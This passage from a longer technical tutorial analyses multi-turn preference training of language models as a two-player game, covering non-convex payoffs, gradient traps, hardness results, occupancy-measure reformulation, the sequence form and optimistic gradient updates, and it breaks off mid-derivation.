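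The example generalizes. A state contains everything said so far, so a conversation never returns to a state it has left. Against a fixed opponent, the payoff is therefore linear in the answer probabilities at any single state, and the diagonal of its Hessian is zero. The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so unless the whole Hessian is zero, it has both positive and negative eigenvalues. This makes the payoff either linear in the whole policy or neither convex nor concave. It is linear only if the value of an answer at one turn never depends on what the policy does at another, and then there would be little reason to train on whole conversations.

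### A trap at the edge

Now start the player at $p = 0$ and $q = 0.2$. It always opens with B, and if it ever did open with A, it would usually follow with D. The derivatives of the value are

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial p} = -0.4 + 0.8q = -0.24, \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial q} = 0.8p = 0.$$

The derivative with respect to $p$ is negative, but $p$ is already zero and cannot decrease. The derivative with respect to $q$ is zero. No small change to the policy raises its value above 0.5, even though the policy $p = q = 1$ has a value of 0.9.

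Turn 2 gets no gradient because the conversation never reaches the choice between C and D, so switching to C alone leaves the value at 0.5. Switching only the opening to A lowers the value to 0.26 because the policy would then choose D, so the value rises only if both choices change.

Training can end at $p = 0$ even if it starts elsewhere. If the player follows the gradient in very small steps, every starting policy with $p + q < 0.5$, which is one eighth of all possible starting points, ends with $p = 0$. For example, from $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.2$, the policy stops choosing A when $q$ has risen only to about 0.22. From any start with $p + q > 0.5$, the same procedure reaches the best policy.

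Self-play doesn't solve the problem. If both copies of the model are at $p = 0$ and $q = 0.2$, each faces an opponent that always plays B, so neither can gain by changing its probabilities by less than 0.3. But an opponent that plays AC beats either copy 90% of the time, so the policy's exploitability is 0.4.

A real language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the trap is a nearly flat region. If the model opens with A in one conversation in a thousand, the derivative with respect to $q$ is 0.0008, and the other 999 sampled conversations contain no information about C and D.

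A KL penalty can help by keeping $p$ away from zero. Suppose the reference policy opens with A half the time and follows A with C 20% of the time. While $q$ stays at 0.2, the penalised objective against B is maximized when the odds of opening with A are $e^{-0.24/\tau}$. With $\tau = 0.1$, $p$ settles near 8%, and turn 2 still receives a useful gradient. With $\tau = 0.01$, $p$ settles near $4 \times 10^{-11}$, which is effectively zero.

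### What the standard theory no longer covers

In a convex-concave game, if neither player can gain by a small change, neither can gain by a large one. The trap shows that this fails for multi-turn policies, so an algorithm can stop moving while still far from equilibrium.

The standard minimax theorem, which says that in a convex-concave game on suitable sets the players do equally well whichever of them commits first, doesn't apply directly either. Without the right curvature, the order can matter. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives a small example in which one player picks $x$ between 0 and 1 to minimise $(x-y)^2$, and the other picks $y$ in the same range to maximise it. If the minimiser chooses last, it copies $y$ and the result is 0. If the maximiser chooses last, it picks the end of the range farther from $x$, and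 the result is at least $\tfrac14$. At every pair of choices, at least one player can do better by switching, so the game has no equilibrium unless the players randomise.

The multi-turn preference game does have an equilibrium, but proving it from the policies takes more work. A common proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires each player's set of best responses to be convex, so that any blend of two best responses is another best response. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) points out that this fails for policies in a broad family of multi-step games. We can see it in the running example by letting the opponent play AD 40% of the time and B 60%. AC and B then each win 66% of the time and AD wins 26%, which gives

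$$V(p,q) = 0.66 - 0.4\,p(1-q).$$

Both $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are best responses, with value 0.66, but the policy halfway between them earns only 0.56.

Lloyd Shapley proved a minimax theorem in 1953 for Markov games in which both players see the same state. His proof works by solving a small game at each state. It doesn't apply directly to two separate conversations, because the players have no common state at which to play the small game.

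### How hard the general problem is

One might hope that a better algorithm could deal with non-convexity in general. There are strong reasons to think that none can.

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis studied smooth objectives without assuming convexity or concavity. They proved that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard, even if each player may fall short by a fixed constant amount. They therefore considered a weaker target, a *local* min-max point, at which neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by moving at most $\delta$. Such a point always exists if $\delta$ is small enough compared with $\epsilon$, but finding one is *PPAD-complete* unless $\delta$ is so small that the problem becomes trivial. This means it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which no efficient general method is known. The best-known problem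 in the class is finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game.

Another result doesn't depend on unproven beliefs about complexity classes. It applies to any algorithm that learns about the objective only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points. In the worst case, the number of queries needed to find a local min-max point grows exponentially in at least one of the number of variables, $1/\epsilon$, and two measures of how quickly the function and its gradient change. Finding a local minimum with no opponent is far easier, because ordinary gradient descent does it in a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon$.

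With a small enough step, gradient descent lowers the objective each time, so the objective measures progress. When one player descends while the other ascends, no such quantity has to fall, and the players can cycle forever. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, argue that their hardness proof reflects this well-known tendency to cycle.

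Bernasconi and Castiglioni also closed a gap in the earlier result, whose hard examples all restricted the players jointly, so that one player's choice limited the other's. Preference training has no such restriction, because each copy of the model may use any policy whatever the other does. The earlier construction used the joint restriction to keep $x$ and $y$ close together. Without it, any incentive for one player to imitate the other gives the other an incentive to move away, because the game is zero-sum. In Bernasconi and Castiglioni's construction, every solution either solves a hard problem about circuits or has $x$ and $y$ nearly equal in some part of the game, where they solve a second hard problem. Finding a local min-max point is therefore PPAD-hard even if each player freely picks numbers between 0 and 1. Unless every problem in PPAD has an efficient solution, no algorithm can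 find these points in general in time polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the problem.

*Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves that min-max optimization is PPAD-hard even for a bilinear objective if the players face different constraints that link their choices. Making the preference game bilinear therefore helps only because the two conversations run separately, so neither player's choices restrict the other's.

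These worst-case results are about objectives that someone can design to be difficult, so they don't prove that the preference game is hard. But they do rule out arguing that a general-purpose min-max algorithm will work here because it works on smooth functions, so a guarantee has to use something specific about conversations.

### Gradient domination

The trap arose because the policy never reached the turn it needed to improve. Traps of this kind disappear if the policy reaches every state with positive probability. We can see why by comparing two formulas that look almost the same.

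Hold the opponent fixed, and let $\bar{Q}^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the Q function averaged over the states and answers the opponent is likely to have reached. Let $d^{\pi}(s)$ be the probability that a conversation under $\pi$ reaches state $s$. To first order, a small step from $\pi$ towards another policy $\tilde\pi$ changes the value in proportion to

$$\langle \nabla V(\pi),\, \tilde\pi - \pi \rangle = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \big(\tilde\pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\, \bar{Q}^{\pi}(s,a).$$

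The actual difference in value between $\pi$ and another policy $\hat\pi$ is

$$V(\hat\pi) - V(\pi) = \sum_s d^{\hat\pi}(s) \sum_a \big(\hat\pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\, \bar{Q}^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The second formula is exact. Wu, Viano and colleagues call it the value difference lemma and use it to analyze their first method. In both formulas, the inner sum measures how much a change at one state would help if the policy stayed the same afterwards. The gradient weights these local gains by how often the *current* policy reaches each state, while the true difference weights them by how often the *new* policy does.

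In the trap, the move from $(0, 0.2)$ to $(1,1)$ has a local gain of −0.24 at turn 1 and 0.64 at turn 2 after A. The new policy reaches both states every time, so the true improvement is $-0.24 + 0.64 = 0.4$. The current policy never reaches the turn-2 state, so the 0.64 has zero weight in the gradient.

Now let $\hat\pi$ be a best response to the opponent, and let $C$ be the largest ratio $d^{\hat\pi}(s)/d^{\pi}(s)$ over all states. If $C$ is finite, replacing one set of weights with the other costs at most a factor of $C$:

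$$V(\hat\pi) - V(\pi) \;\le\; C\, \max_{\tilde\pi}\, \langle \nabla V(\pi),\, \tilde\pi - \pi \rangle.$$

This property is called *gradient domination*. When no small step improves the objective, the right-hand side is zero, so no other policy does better. Every local maximum is therefore a global maximum, even though the function can curve upward in some places and downward in others.

For example, at $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.2$, the best response to B reaches turn 2 after A ten times as often as the current policy does, so $C = 10$. The largest first-order gain is 0.088, so the inequality bounds the distance from the best value by 0.88. The true distance is 0.424. The gradient at this point still pushes $p$ towards zero, so $C$ has to stay finite throughout training. If a rule forces the policy to open with A at least 10% of the time, $q$ keeps rising until it passes 0.5, after which opening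 with A becomes the better choice and $p$ rises too.

*Hidden convexity* is another way to describe the same structure. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) calls a function hidden convex if it becomes convex after a change of variables, provided one can undo the change without small differences becoming arbitrarily large. In these games, the new variables are the *occupancy measure*, the probabilities of reaching each state and giving each answer there. The paper derives gradient domination from this property. The example also shows why the change of variables must be reversible. At $p = 0$, every value of $q$ leads to the same behavior, so one can't recover $q$ from it.

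### From better landscapes to convergence

If gradient domination holds for each player with the opponent fixed, then any stationary point, meaning a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by a small step, is a Nash equilibrium. Barakat and colleagues prove this for games with any number of players and a broad range of payoffs, as long as every policy reaches every state. Similarly, if the joint first-order gain is at most $\epsilon$, the policies are within $C\epsilon$ of equilibrium.

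Their theorem assumes that payoffs are jointly concave in all the players' occupancy measures. This excludes products of two occupancy measures, and the preference payoff, written in the natural way, is such a product. The inequality in the previous section doesn't need this assumption, because each player faces a Markov decision process when the opponent is fixed.

Although stationary points are equilibria, two players who each follow their own gradient can circle without reaching one, even in a one-turn game. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich overcame this problem for zero-sum Markov games by making one player learn much more slowly than the other. The fast player then stays close to a best response, and the slow player in effect improves its result against a worst-case opponent. Each player needs to observe only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. They proved that the number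 of episodes required is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, the size of the game and a ratio similar to $C$, and described this as the first such guarantee for independent learners in these games.

The guarantee covers only the slow player's policies, and only on average, so a randomly chosen policy from the run is good in expectation but the last one may not be. The theorem's step sizes are also tiny. For a target error of 0.1, ignoring constants, they are $10^{-6}$ for the fast player and about $3 \times 10^{-11}$ for the slow one. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich did not try to optimise them and expect that others can improve them.

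Kalogiannis and colleagues obtained explicit convergence rates for zero-sum *convex Markov games*, in which a player's payoff can be a curved function of its occupancy measure instead of a sum of rewards. They add a small penalty on one player's squared occupancy measure, which makes that player's best response unique and prevents it from jumping when the opponent changes slightly. In their first algorithm, one player takes many steps for each step of the other, and the number of iterations needed to reach error $\epsilon$ grows as $\epsilon^{-5.5}$. In their second, the players take turns, and the number grows as $\epsilon^{-6}$, so halving the error can take 64 times as many iterations. They tested both algorithms on repeated rock-paper-scissors with an extra, useless move. Exploitability fell towards a small positive level instead of zero, because the penalty slightly changes the solution.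 A larger penalty sped up convergence but left a more exploitable policy.

Barakat and colleagues obtain a faster rate of $\epsilon^{-2}$ iterations with exact gradients, but only for *potential games*, where a single function measures every player's gain from changing its policy. That function provides the measure of progress that gradient descent-ascent lacks. A game between two policies that each try to beat the other generally has no such function.

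### What it takes to reach every state

Kalogiannis and colleagues list multi-step language model alignment as a direct application of their framework. The framework doesn't match this setting exactly in one respect: its players choose actions based on a shared state, whereas each copy of the model responds based only on its own conversation.

The larger obstacle is the assumption that every state can be reached. Theorists usually satisfy it by starting the game in every state with some positive probability. But a conversation starts from an opening request, and its later states contain the model's own earlier answers. Starting in every state would mean beginning training conversations from every possible history, including ones that neither copy of the model would produce.

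Even where this is possible, the resulting bound is weak. The gradient-domination inequality of Kalogiannis and colleagues contains the factor $(1-\gamma)\min_s \rho(s)/(2\sqrt{2})$, where $\rho(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. With a thousand equally likely starting states and $\gamma = 0.9$, the inequality allows a policy's distance from the best response to be up to about 28,000 times the first-order gain. The small conversation tree in the previous section had far more than a thousand states, with $10^{18}$ at turn ten.

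Without such artificial starts, the ratio $C$ depends on how likely the current policy is to give the same answers as a best response. The user's reply probabilities cancel because they are the same under both policies. If a best response always gives one particular answer at each turn and the current policy gives that answer 10% of the time, the ratio is 10 at the second turn and $10^9$ at the tenth. Forcing the model to try every answer occasionally doesn't help much, because a language model has so many possible answers that the probability of each would still be tiny.

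Removing the visit probability from the update can reduce the problem. The idealised form of MPO, Wu, Viano and colleagues' first method, updates the policy at every state according to the Q function there, however rarely conversations reach that state. In the trap, this would raise $q$ even at $p = 0$, because C does much better than D against B. But the method then needs the Q function at states the policy never visits. The practical version estimates it from conversations that the current model generates, so it still gets no data from parts of the tree that the model never enters.

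## Rewriting the game over occupancy measures

The multi-turn objective is nonlinear because it multiplies the probabilities of one player's choices at different turns. In the running example, the probability of opening with A and continuing with C is $pq$. Wu, Viano and colleagues remove such products by treating the probability of reaching each point in a conversation as a separate variable. Replacing $pq$ with a single variable $d(\text{AC})$ makes the payoff linear in $d(\text{AC})$. The new variables can't take arbitrary values, because some policy has to be able to produce them.

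### Probability flowing through a conversation

Fix the opening request $s_1$. The *occupancy measure* of a policy $\pi$ consists of the numbers

$$d_h^{\pi}(s,a \mid s_1) = \Pr(s_h = s,\; a_h = a \mid s_1),$$

one for each turn $h$, state $s$ and answer $a$. Each is the probability that the conversation is in state $s$ at turn $h$ and that the policy gives answer $a$ there. The user's behavior counts too. If the policy gives a certain first answer half the time, the user responds to it with a certain message 30% of the time, and the policy then gives a certain second answer 40% of the time, the occupancy of that second answer is $0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.06$.

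A set of numbers $d$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies the *Bellman flow constraints* (with the condition on $s_1$ left out of the notation):

$$\sum_a d_1(s_1,a) = 1,$$

$$\sum_a d_{h+1}(\hat{s},a) = \sum_{s,a} f(\hat{s} \mid s,a)\, d_h(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } \hat{s} \text{ and every } h < H,$$

$$d_h(s,a) \ge 0.$$

The first line holds because every conversation starts at $s_1$ and the policy always gives some answer. In the second line, the left side is the total probability of being in state $\hat{s}$ at turn $h+1$, whatever answer follows. The right side is the probability of arriving there from turn $h$. The two sides are equal because the policy always gives some answer at $\hat{s}$ too. A state contains the whole conversation so far, so only one earlier state and answer can lead to it, and the sum on the right has only one nonzero term.

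These equations are all linear in $d$, because the policy doesn't appear in them and the user's reply probabilities $f$ are fixed. The policy determines how the inflow at each state divides among the answers, and the constraints allow any division.

In the example, where the user's replies are fixed, the constraints are

$$d(\text{A}) + d(\text{B}) = 1, \qquad d(\text{AC}) + d(\text{AD}) = d(\text{A}).$$

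Substituting the second into the first leaves three non-negative numbers, $d(\text{AC})$, $d(\text{AD})$ and $d(\text{B})$, that add up to 1. The allowed points form a triangle whose corners are the policies that always produce AC, always produce AD and always produce B.

In general the allowed set is a *convex polytope*, a polygon generalised to any number of dimensions. Finitely many linear equations and inequalities define it, and it is bounded because no probability exceeds 1. It is convex because if two points satisfy these constraints, so does any weighted average of them. Its corners correspond to the policies that never randomise, and policies that differ only at states they never reach share a corner.

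### Reading the policy back

To get a policy from an occupancy measure, divide by the state's total:

$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{d_h(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d_h(s,a')}.$$

For example, if AC, AD and B have occupancies 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the policy opens with A 40% of the time and follows A with C 25% of the time. A policy obtained this way reproduces the original occupancy measure because it splits each state's inflow among its actions in the same proportions. The two formulations are therefore equivalent, and an equilibrium over occupancy measures is also an equilibrium over policies.

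The formula fails at states where the total is zero. *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 1999) lets the player choose arbitrarily there, for instance by giving every option the same probability. The choice can't affect the payoff, because the policy never reaches such a state and an opponent in a separate conversation can't push it there. A deployed model might still reach one if someone edits the transcript or changes the sampling settings, and the equilibrium doesn't guarantee how well the model would then do.

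When the total is tiny but positive, small errors in the occupancy measure can become large errors in the policy. For example, if a policy opens with A once in a thousand conversations, moving 0.0005 of probability from AD to AC changes $q$ by 0.5. These errors have little effect on the payoff because they occur at rarely visited states.

### Why the payoff becomes bilinear

The judge compares pairs of conversations, so the payoff depends on the joint probability that one player is at $(s,a)$ and the other at $(s',a')$. Once the opening request is fixed, the two conversations are independent, so the joint probability is a product:

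$$d_h^{\pi,\pi'}(s,a,s',a' \mid s_1) = d_h^{\pi}(s,a \mid s_1)\; d_h^{\pi'}(s',a' \mid s_1).$$

We can multiply the two players' probabilities only if the request is fixed. Suppose two opening requests are equally likely. Both players always receive the same one, so they are both discussing the first request half the time, but multiplying their unconditional probabilities would give a quarter.

Writing $r(s,a,s',a')$ for the probability that the judge prefers $[s,a]$ to $[s',a']$, the objective becomes

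$$\max_{d}\,\min_{d'}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_1}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s,a,s',a'} d_h(s,a \mid s_1)\; r(s,a,s',a')\; d'_h(s',a' \mid s_1)\right],$$

where $d$ and $d'$ both satisfy the flow constraints. Every term is one variable of the first player, times a fixed number, times one variable of the second. No term multiplies two variables of the same player. Holding $d'$ fixed, we can collect everything the first player needs to know about the opponent into an average payoff,

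$$\bar{r}_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} r(s,a,s',a')\, d'_h(s',a'),$$

and the objective is then the linear function $\sum_h \sum_{s,a} d_h(s,a)\, \bar{r}_h(s,a)$.

The constraints for one opening request don't involve the variables for another, so the game for each request can be solved separately. This holds for a table of probabilities but not for a neural network, where one set of weights determines the answers to every request.

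Against an opponent who always plays B, the payoff in the example is

$$0.9\,d(\text{AC}) + 0.1\,d(\text{AD}) + 0.5\,d(\text{B}).$$

Substituting $pq$, $p(1-q)$ and $1-p$ for the three occupancies gives back the earlier function $0.5 - 0.4p + 0.8pq$, which is neither convex nor concave. The game is the same, and the curvature comes entirely from describing the policy by $p$ and $q$.

### Solving the game by linear programming

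The payoff is bilinear and both players choose from convex polytopes, so the minimax theorem applies here, although it didn't apply directly to the policies. An equilibrium therefore exists. Von Stengel shows that the theorem follows from the duality of linear programs, which maximise or minimise a linear function under linear constraints. His argument also gives a way to compute the equilibrium.

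The best response to a fixed opponent $d'$ maximises $\sum_h \sum_{s,a} d_h(s,a)\,\bar{r}_h(s,a)$ under the flow constraints. This is the standard linear program for a Markov decision process with reward $\bar{r}$.

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second linear program with one variable for each constraint of the first and, in this case, the same optimal value. The flow constraints come one per state, so the dual has a variable $V_h(s)$ for each state. It minimises $V_1(s_1)$ subject to

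$$V_h(s) \;\ge\; \bar{r}_h(s,a) + \sum_{\hat{s}} f(\hat{s} \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(\hat{s}) \quad \text{for every } h, s \text{ and } a,$$

with $V_{H+1} = 0$. A state's value must be at least as high as what any answer there can earn, counting the turns that follow. Making $V_1(s_1)$ as small as possible brings it down to the best total that any policy can achieve against $d'$. The dual variables are thus the value functions of reinforcement learning, with an inequality for each answer in place of the Bellman equation's maximum.

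Because $\bar{r}$ is linear in $d'$, the inequalities stay linear when $d'$ is a variable rather than fixed. Minimising $V_1(s_1)$ over both $V$ and $d'$, with $d'$ subject to its own flow constraints, finds the opponent against whom the best response earns least. Because the preference game is symmetric, this opponent's policy is an equilibrium policy for either player, and the optimal value is $H/2$. A standard solver can solve the problem in one run, with no step sizes to tune and no cycling.

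The example is small enough to solve by hand. Leave out the first turn, which is always a tie, and count each conversation's win rate relative to 50%. At equilibrium, no conversation may do better than a tie against $d$:

$$-0.2\,d(\text{AD}) + 0.4\,d(\text{B}) \le 0 \quad \text{(for AC)},$$

$$0.2\,d(\text{AC}) - 0.4\,d(\text{B}) \le 0 \quad \text{(for AD)},$$

$$-0.4\,d(\text{AC}) + 0.4\,d(\text{AD}) \le 0 \quad \text{(for B)}.$$

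Together, these give $2d(\text{B}) \le d(\text{AD}) \le d(\text{AC}) \le 2d(\text{B})$. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Since the three occupancies add up to 1, the only solution is $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$ for (AC, AD, B), the equilibrium given earlier. The corresponding policy has $p = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$ and $q = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. All three inequalities then hold with equality, so every conversation ties against this policy and no policy can beat it.

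### What happens to the trap

In the original variables, no small change helped a player at $p = 0$ and $q = 0.2$ against an opponent who always played B. In the new variables, every player with $p = 0$ is at the corner $(0, 0, 1)$, whatever its $q$. From there, moving 1% of the probability from B to AC raises the payoff from 0.5 to 0.504. The new point, $(0.01, 0, 0.99)$, corresponds to $p = 0.01$ and $q = 1$. A short step between occupancy measures can therefore be a long one between policies. Here $q$ jumps from 0.2 to 1, which is impossible in a small step in $p$ and $q$.

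The same holds for any number of turns. Against a fixed opponent, the payoff is linear in the occupancy measure, so moving 1% of the way towards a better one gives exactly 1% of the gain. If no small step improves the payoff, then no large step does either. Gradient domination gave a similar guarantee for policies, but only up to a factor $C$ that could be as large as $10^9$ by the tenth turn, whereas here the factor is 1.

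However, the calculation assumes the player knows that AC beats B 90% of the time. Changing the variables doesn't provide that information when the only conversations judged during training are the model's own.

### Averaging occupancies and averaging policies

Averaging policies state by state can create conversations that none of them would produce. Averaging their occupancy measures can't. The table compares the two for the policies $(p,q) = (1,1)$, which always produces AC, and $(0,0)$, which always produces B:

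| | AC | AD | B | $p$ | $q$ | Win rate against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the policies | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the occupancy measures | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |

The policy $(0,0)$ never starts with A, so its choice of D after A gets no weight when we average the occupancy measures. Averaging the policies instead gives that choice as much weight as the choice of C in $(1,1)$.

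In general, the policy that one reads back from the average of $T$ occupancy measures is

$$\bar{\pi}_h(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_h^{\pi^t}(s)\, \pi_h^t(a \mid s)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_h^{\pi^t}(s)},$$

where $d_h^{\pi^t}(s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi^t$ reaches $s$. Each policy counts at a state in proportion to how often it gets there. If one policy opens with A 90% of the time and then chooses C 20% of the time, and another opens with A 10% of the time and then always chooses C, the combined policy chooses C after A 28% of the time. A plain average would give 60%.

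Wu, Viano and colleagues prove by induction over turns that $\bar{\pi}$ has the averaged occupancy measure. All the policies start at the same request, so the claim holds for the first state. If $\bar{\pi}$ reaches a later state with the average of the policies' probabilities, multiplying that average by the formula above cancels the denominator and leaves the average probability of being in that state and giving answer $a$. Given the state and the answer, the user's reply has the same probability under every policy, so the claim also holds at the next turn.

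Since the payoff is linear in the occupancy measure, the combined policy's payoff against any opponent is the average of the original policies' payoffs against that opponent. Proofs that an algorithm converges on average rely on this property, which state-by-state averages of policies lack.

With neural networks, one can get the same effect by saving every version of the model, drawing one at random at the start of each conversation, and using it throughout. Drawing a new version at every turn would bring back the problem in the table's first row, because the second version might continue from an opening it would never have produced.

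### Games with one shared state

The factorisation depends on the two players having separate conversations. In an ordinary Markov game, where both players' actions affect a shared state, the joint probability does not split into one factor per player.

Suppose each player first chooses left or right, and the next state is "match" if they chose the same and "mismatch" otherwise. If both choose at random, they reach "match" half the time. Since they are always in the same state, the probability that both are in "match" is also one half. Multiplying their separate probabilities would give a quarter.

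The set of possible occupancy measures also stops being convex. If both players always go left, they always match, and the same is true if both always go right. In the average of these two cases, each player goes left half the time but the game always reaches "match". Players who choose independently can't produce this average, because if each goes left half the time, they match only half the time. *Convex Markov Games* gives a numerical example of two feasible occupancy measures whose midpoint is infeasible. If one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and its set of occupancy measures is convex again. Convexity fails only when both policies can change, as they do in a search for equilibrium.

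Algorithms for shared-state games usually work state by state. The method in *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2021) approximately solves a small zero-sum game at every state, using current estimates of the values of later states. It then improves those estimates by fixing one player's policy and computing the other's best response, and repeats both steps. One could apply this to the preference game by treating each pair of conversations as a single state, but the resulting policies would need access to the opponent's conversation. Wu, Viano and colleagues regard occupancy measures as fundamental to their method because they let each player learn a policy that depends only on its own conversation.

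*Provably Efficient Fictitious Play Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) also studies games with this separation, which it calls a "factored independent transition". Like MPO, its algorithm keeps the policies as variables and updates each state's answer probabilities separately, using payoffs averaged over the states that the opponent is likely to have reached.

### The sequence form

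Game theorists studying *extensive games* found nearly the same change of variables long before anyone applied it to language models. In these games, a tree describes every possible course of play, and a player may not see all of the other's moves, as in poker.

The traditional way to solve such a game was to list each player's complete plans, which specify a move for every situation that could arise, and then solve one large matrix game over the plans. The number of plans usually grows exponentially with the size of the tree. *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (von Stengel, 1996) describes an alternative called the *sequence form*, which replaces complete plans with sequences of consecutive moves by one player. Von Stengel credits the central idea to several people working independently, the earliest being I. V. Romanovskii in 1962, whose work English-speaking researchers overlooked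 for decades.

Each sequence $\sigma$ gets a variable $x(\sigma)$, the product of the probabilities with which the player makes the moves in it. The empty sequence has $x(\varnothing) = 1$. At every decision point, the variables for the sequences that continue from it must add up to the variable for the sequence that led there:

$$\sum_{c} x(\sigma c) = x(\sigma).$$

This is the flow constraint without the user. Von Stengel's lecture slides, *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, give the same motivation. The expected payoff is nonlinear in the probabilities of single moves, so a new variable replaces each product of these probabilities. Division recovers the move probabilities, and a linear program like the one derived above finds the equilibrium.

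An occupancy measure includes the probabilities of the user's replies, while the sequence form multiplies them into the payoffs. In the earlier calculation with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the occupancy was 0.06, whereas the sequence form has $x = 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ and puts the user's 0.3 into the payoff table. When every state is a full history, the two formulations differ only by these fixed factors. They are identical in the running example because the user's replies are certain.

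The sequence form can also handle some games in which occupancy measures fail. Since $x(\sigma)$ contains only the player's own probabilities, the probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of one factor from each player and one for chance. This holds even if both players act in the same history, as two models would in a debate with one transcript. In the left-right game, occupancy measures failed because left-left and right-right were merged into the single state "match". The tree keeps all four pairs of opening moves separate, so the payoff is linear in each player's variables. The sequence form requires only *perfect recall*, meaning that players remember their own earlier moves and what they knew when they made them. A model that receives its whole conversation at every turn satisfies this requirement.

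### One variable for every conversation

The occupancy measure has far fewer variables than there are complete plans. In a two-turn conversation with ten possible answers at each turn and ten possible user replies in between, a complete plan chooses a first answer and then a second answer for each possible reply. This makes $10 \times 10^{10} = 10^{11}$ plans, even ignoring choices that the plan never reaches. The occupancy measure has 10 variables for the first turn and 1,000 for the second.

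But the number of variables still grows with the number of possible conversations, reaching $10^{19}$ at turn ten. The judge's table is larger, with $10^{38}$ pairs at that turn alone. The size of von Stengel's linear program is linear in the size of the game tree, but the tree for the preference game contains every pair of conversations, so its size is roughly the square of the number of single conversations. In most extensive games the payoff table is sparse because few pairs of sequences lead to an end of the game. Here the judge can compare any two conversations that start from the same request, so almost every entry at each turn matters.

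Merging states can reduce the number of variables when the full history is unnecessary. If both the user's next message and the judge's verdict depended only on the latest message and answer, each turn after the first would need ten states and 100 variables, and ten turns would need 910 variables in total. The flow constraints would still work, with several terms on the right-hand side. But real conversations depend on much more than the last message, and real models have far more than ten possible answers. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about $10^{450}$ possible answers of exactly 100 tokens, so its preference game is far too large to solve by linear programming.

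A language model represents an occupancy measure without storing it. The occupancy measure of any policy satisfies the flow constraints, and each turn of a generated conversation is a sample from it. Wu, Viano and colleagues define their optimistic update over occupancy measures, where the objective is bilinear, and then use the multipliers of the flow constraints to convert that update into one on the policy's answer probabilities.

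## The optimistic update, step by step

The preference game is bilinear in the players' occupancy measures, but it has far too many variables to solve as a linear program, so training has to improve the policy in small steps. Gradient descent-ascent, the obvious method, has both players follow their own gradients at the same time, and it fails even on the simplest bilinear game.

### Plain descent-ascent spirals outwards

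Take the earlier game $f(x,y) = xy$, where the first player minimises and the second maximises. The solution is $(0,0)$. With step size $\eta$, the players move to

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t.$$

If we square both and add them, the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

The distance from the solution therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ at every step. With $\eta = 0.1$, the factor is about 1.005, and after 1,000 steps the players are $1.01^{500} \approx 145$ times as far from it as when they started.

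Each step is at right angles to the line from the current point to the solution, so it follows the tangent of a circle around the solution and ends slightly outside that circle. A smaller step size slows this outward spiral but can't reverse it. A full lap takes about 63 steps and adds 37% to the distance from the solution with $\eta = 0.1$, compared with about 628 steps and 3% with $\eta = 0.01$.

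The players can keep circling even when they are confined to a bounded set, as probabilities are. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) shows this on a toy version of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces data and another tries to distinguish it from real data. The producer only has to learn the average of a distribution, the point $(3,4)$. Plain descent-ascent circled this point indefinitely. Adding momentum or a gradient penalty, or giving one player extra steps, narrowed the circle but didn't eliminate it.

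Another remedy is to have the players take turns, with the second responding to the first's new position. On $xy$, this keeps their distance from equilibrium within fixed bounds, but they still circle. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves that the average of the positions then approaches equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$ after $T$ steps, if some equilibrium lies in the interior of the allowed set. In preference training, taking turns would require two separate models, because the player who moves second faces a different opponent.

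### Predicting the next gradient

Plain descent-ascent moves away from the equilibrium because each player responds to the opponent's current position while the opponent is also moving. The *proximal point method* instead uses the gradient at the *next* point, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_{t+1}$ and $y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_{t+1}$. This is plain descent-ascent run backwards, so each step divides the distance to the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. But the players would have to solve for both new positions at once, which in a large game is about as hard as the original problem.

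The optimistic step estimates the next gradient by assuming that it will change as much as it did last time. If $g_t$ is the current gradient, the estimate is $g_t + (g_t - g_{t-1}) = 2g_t - g_{t-1}$. On $xy$, this gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 2\eta y_t + \eta y_{t-1}, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 2\eta x_t - \eta x_{t-1}.$$

To see how fast the distance changes, write the two positions as one complex number, $z = x + iy$, whose size $|z|$ is the distance from the solution. The plain step is then $z_{t+1} = (1+i\eta)z_t$, and the optimistic step is

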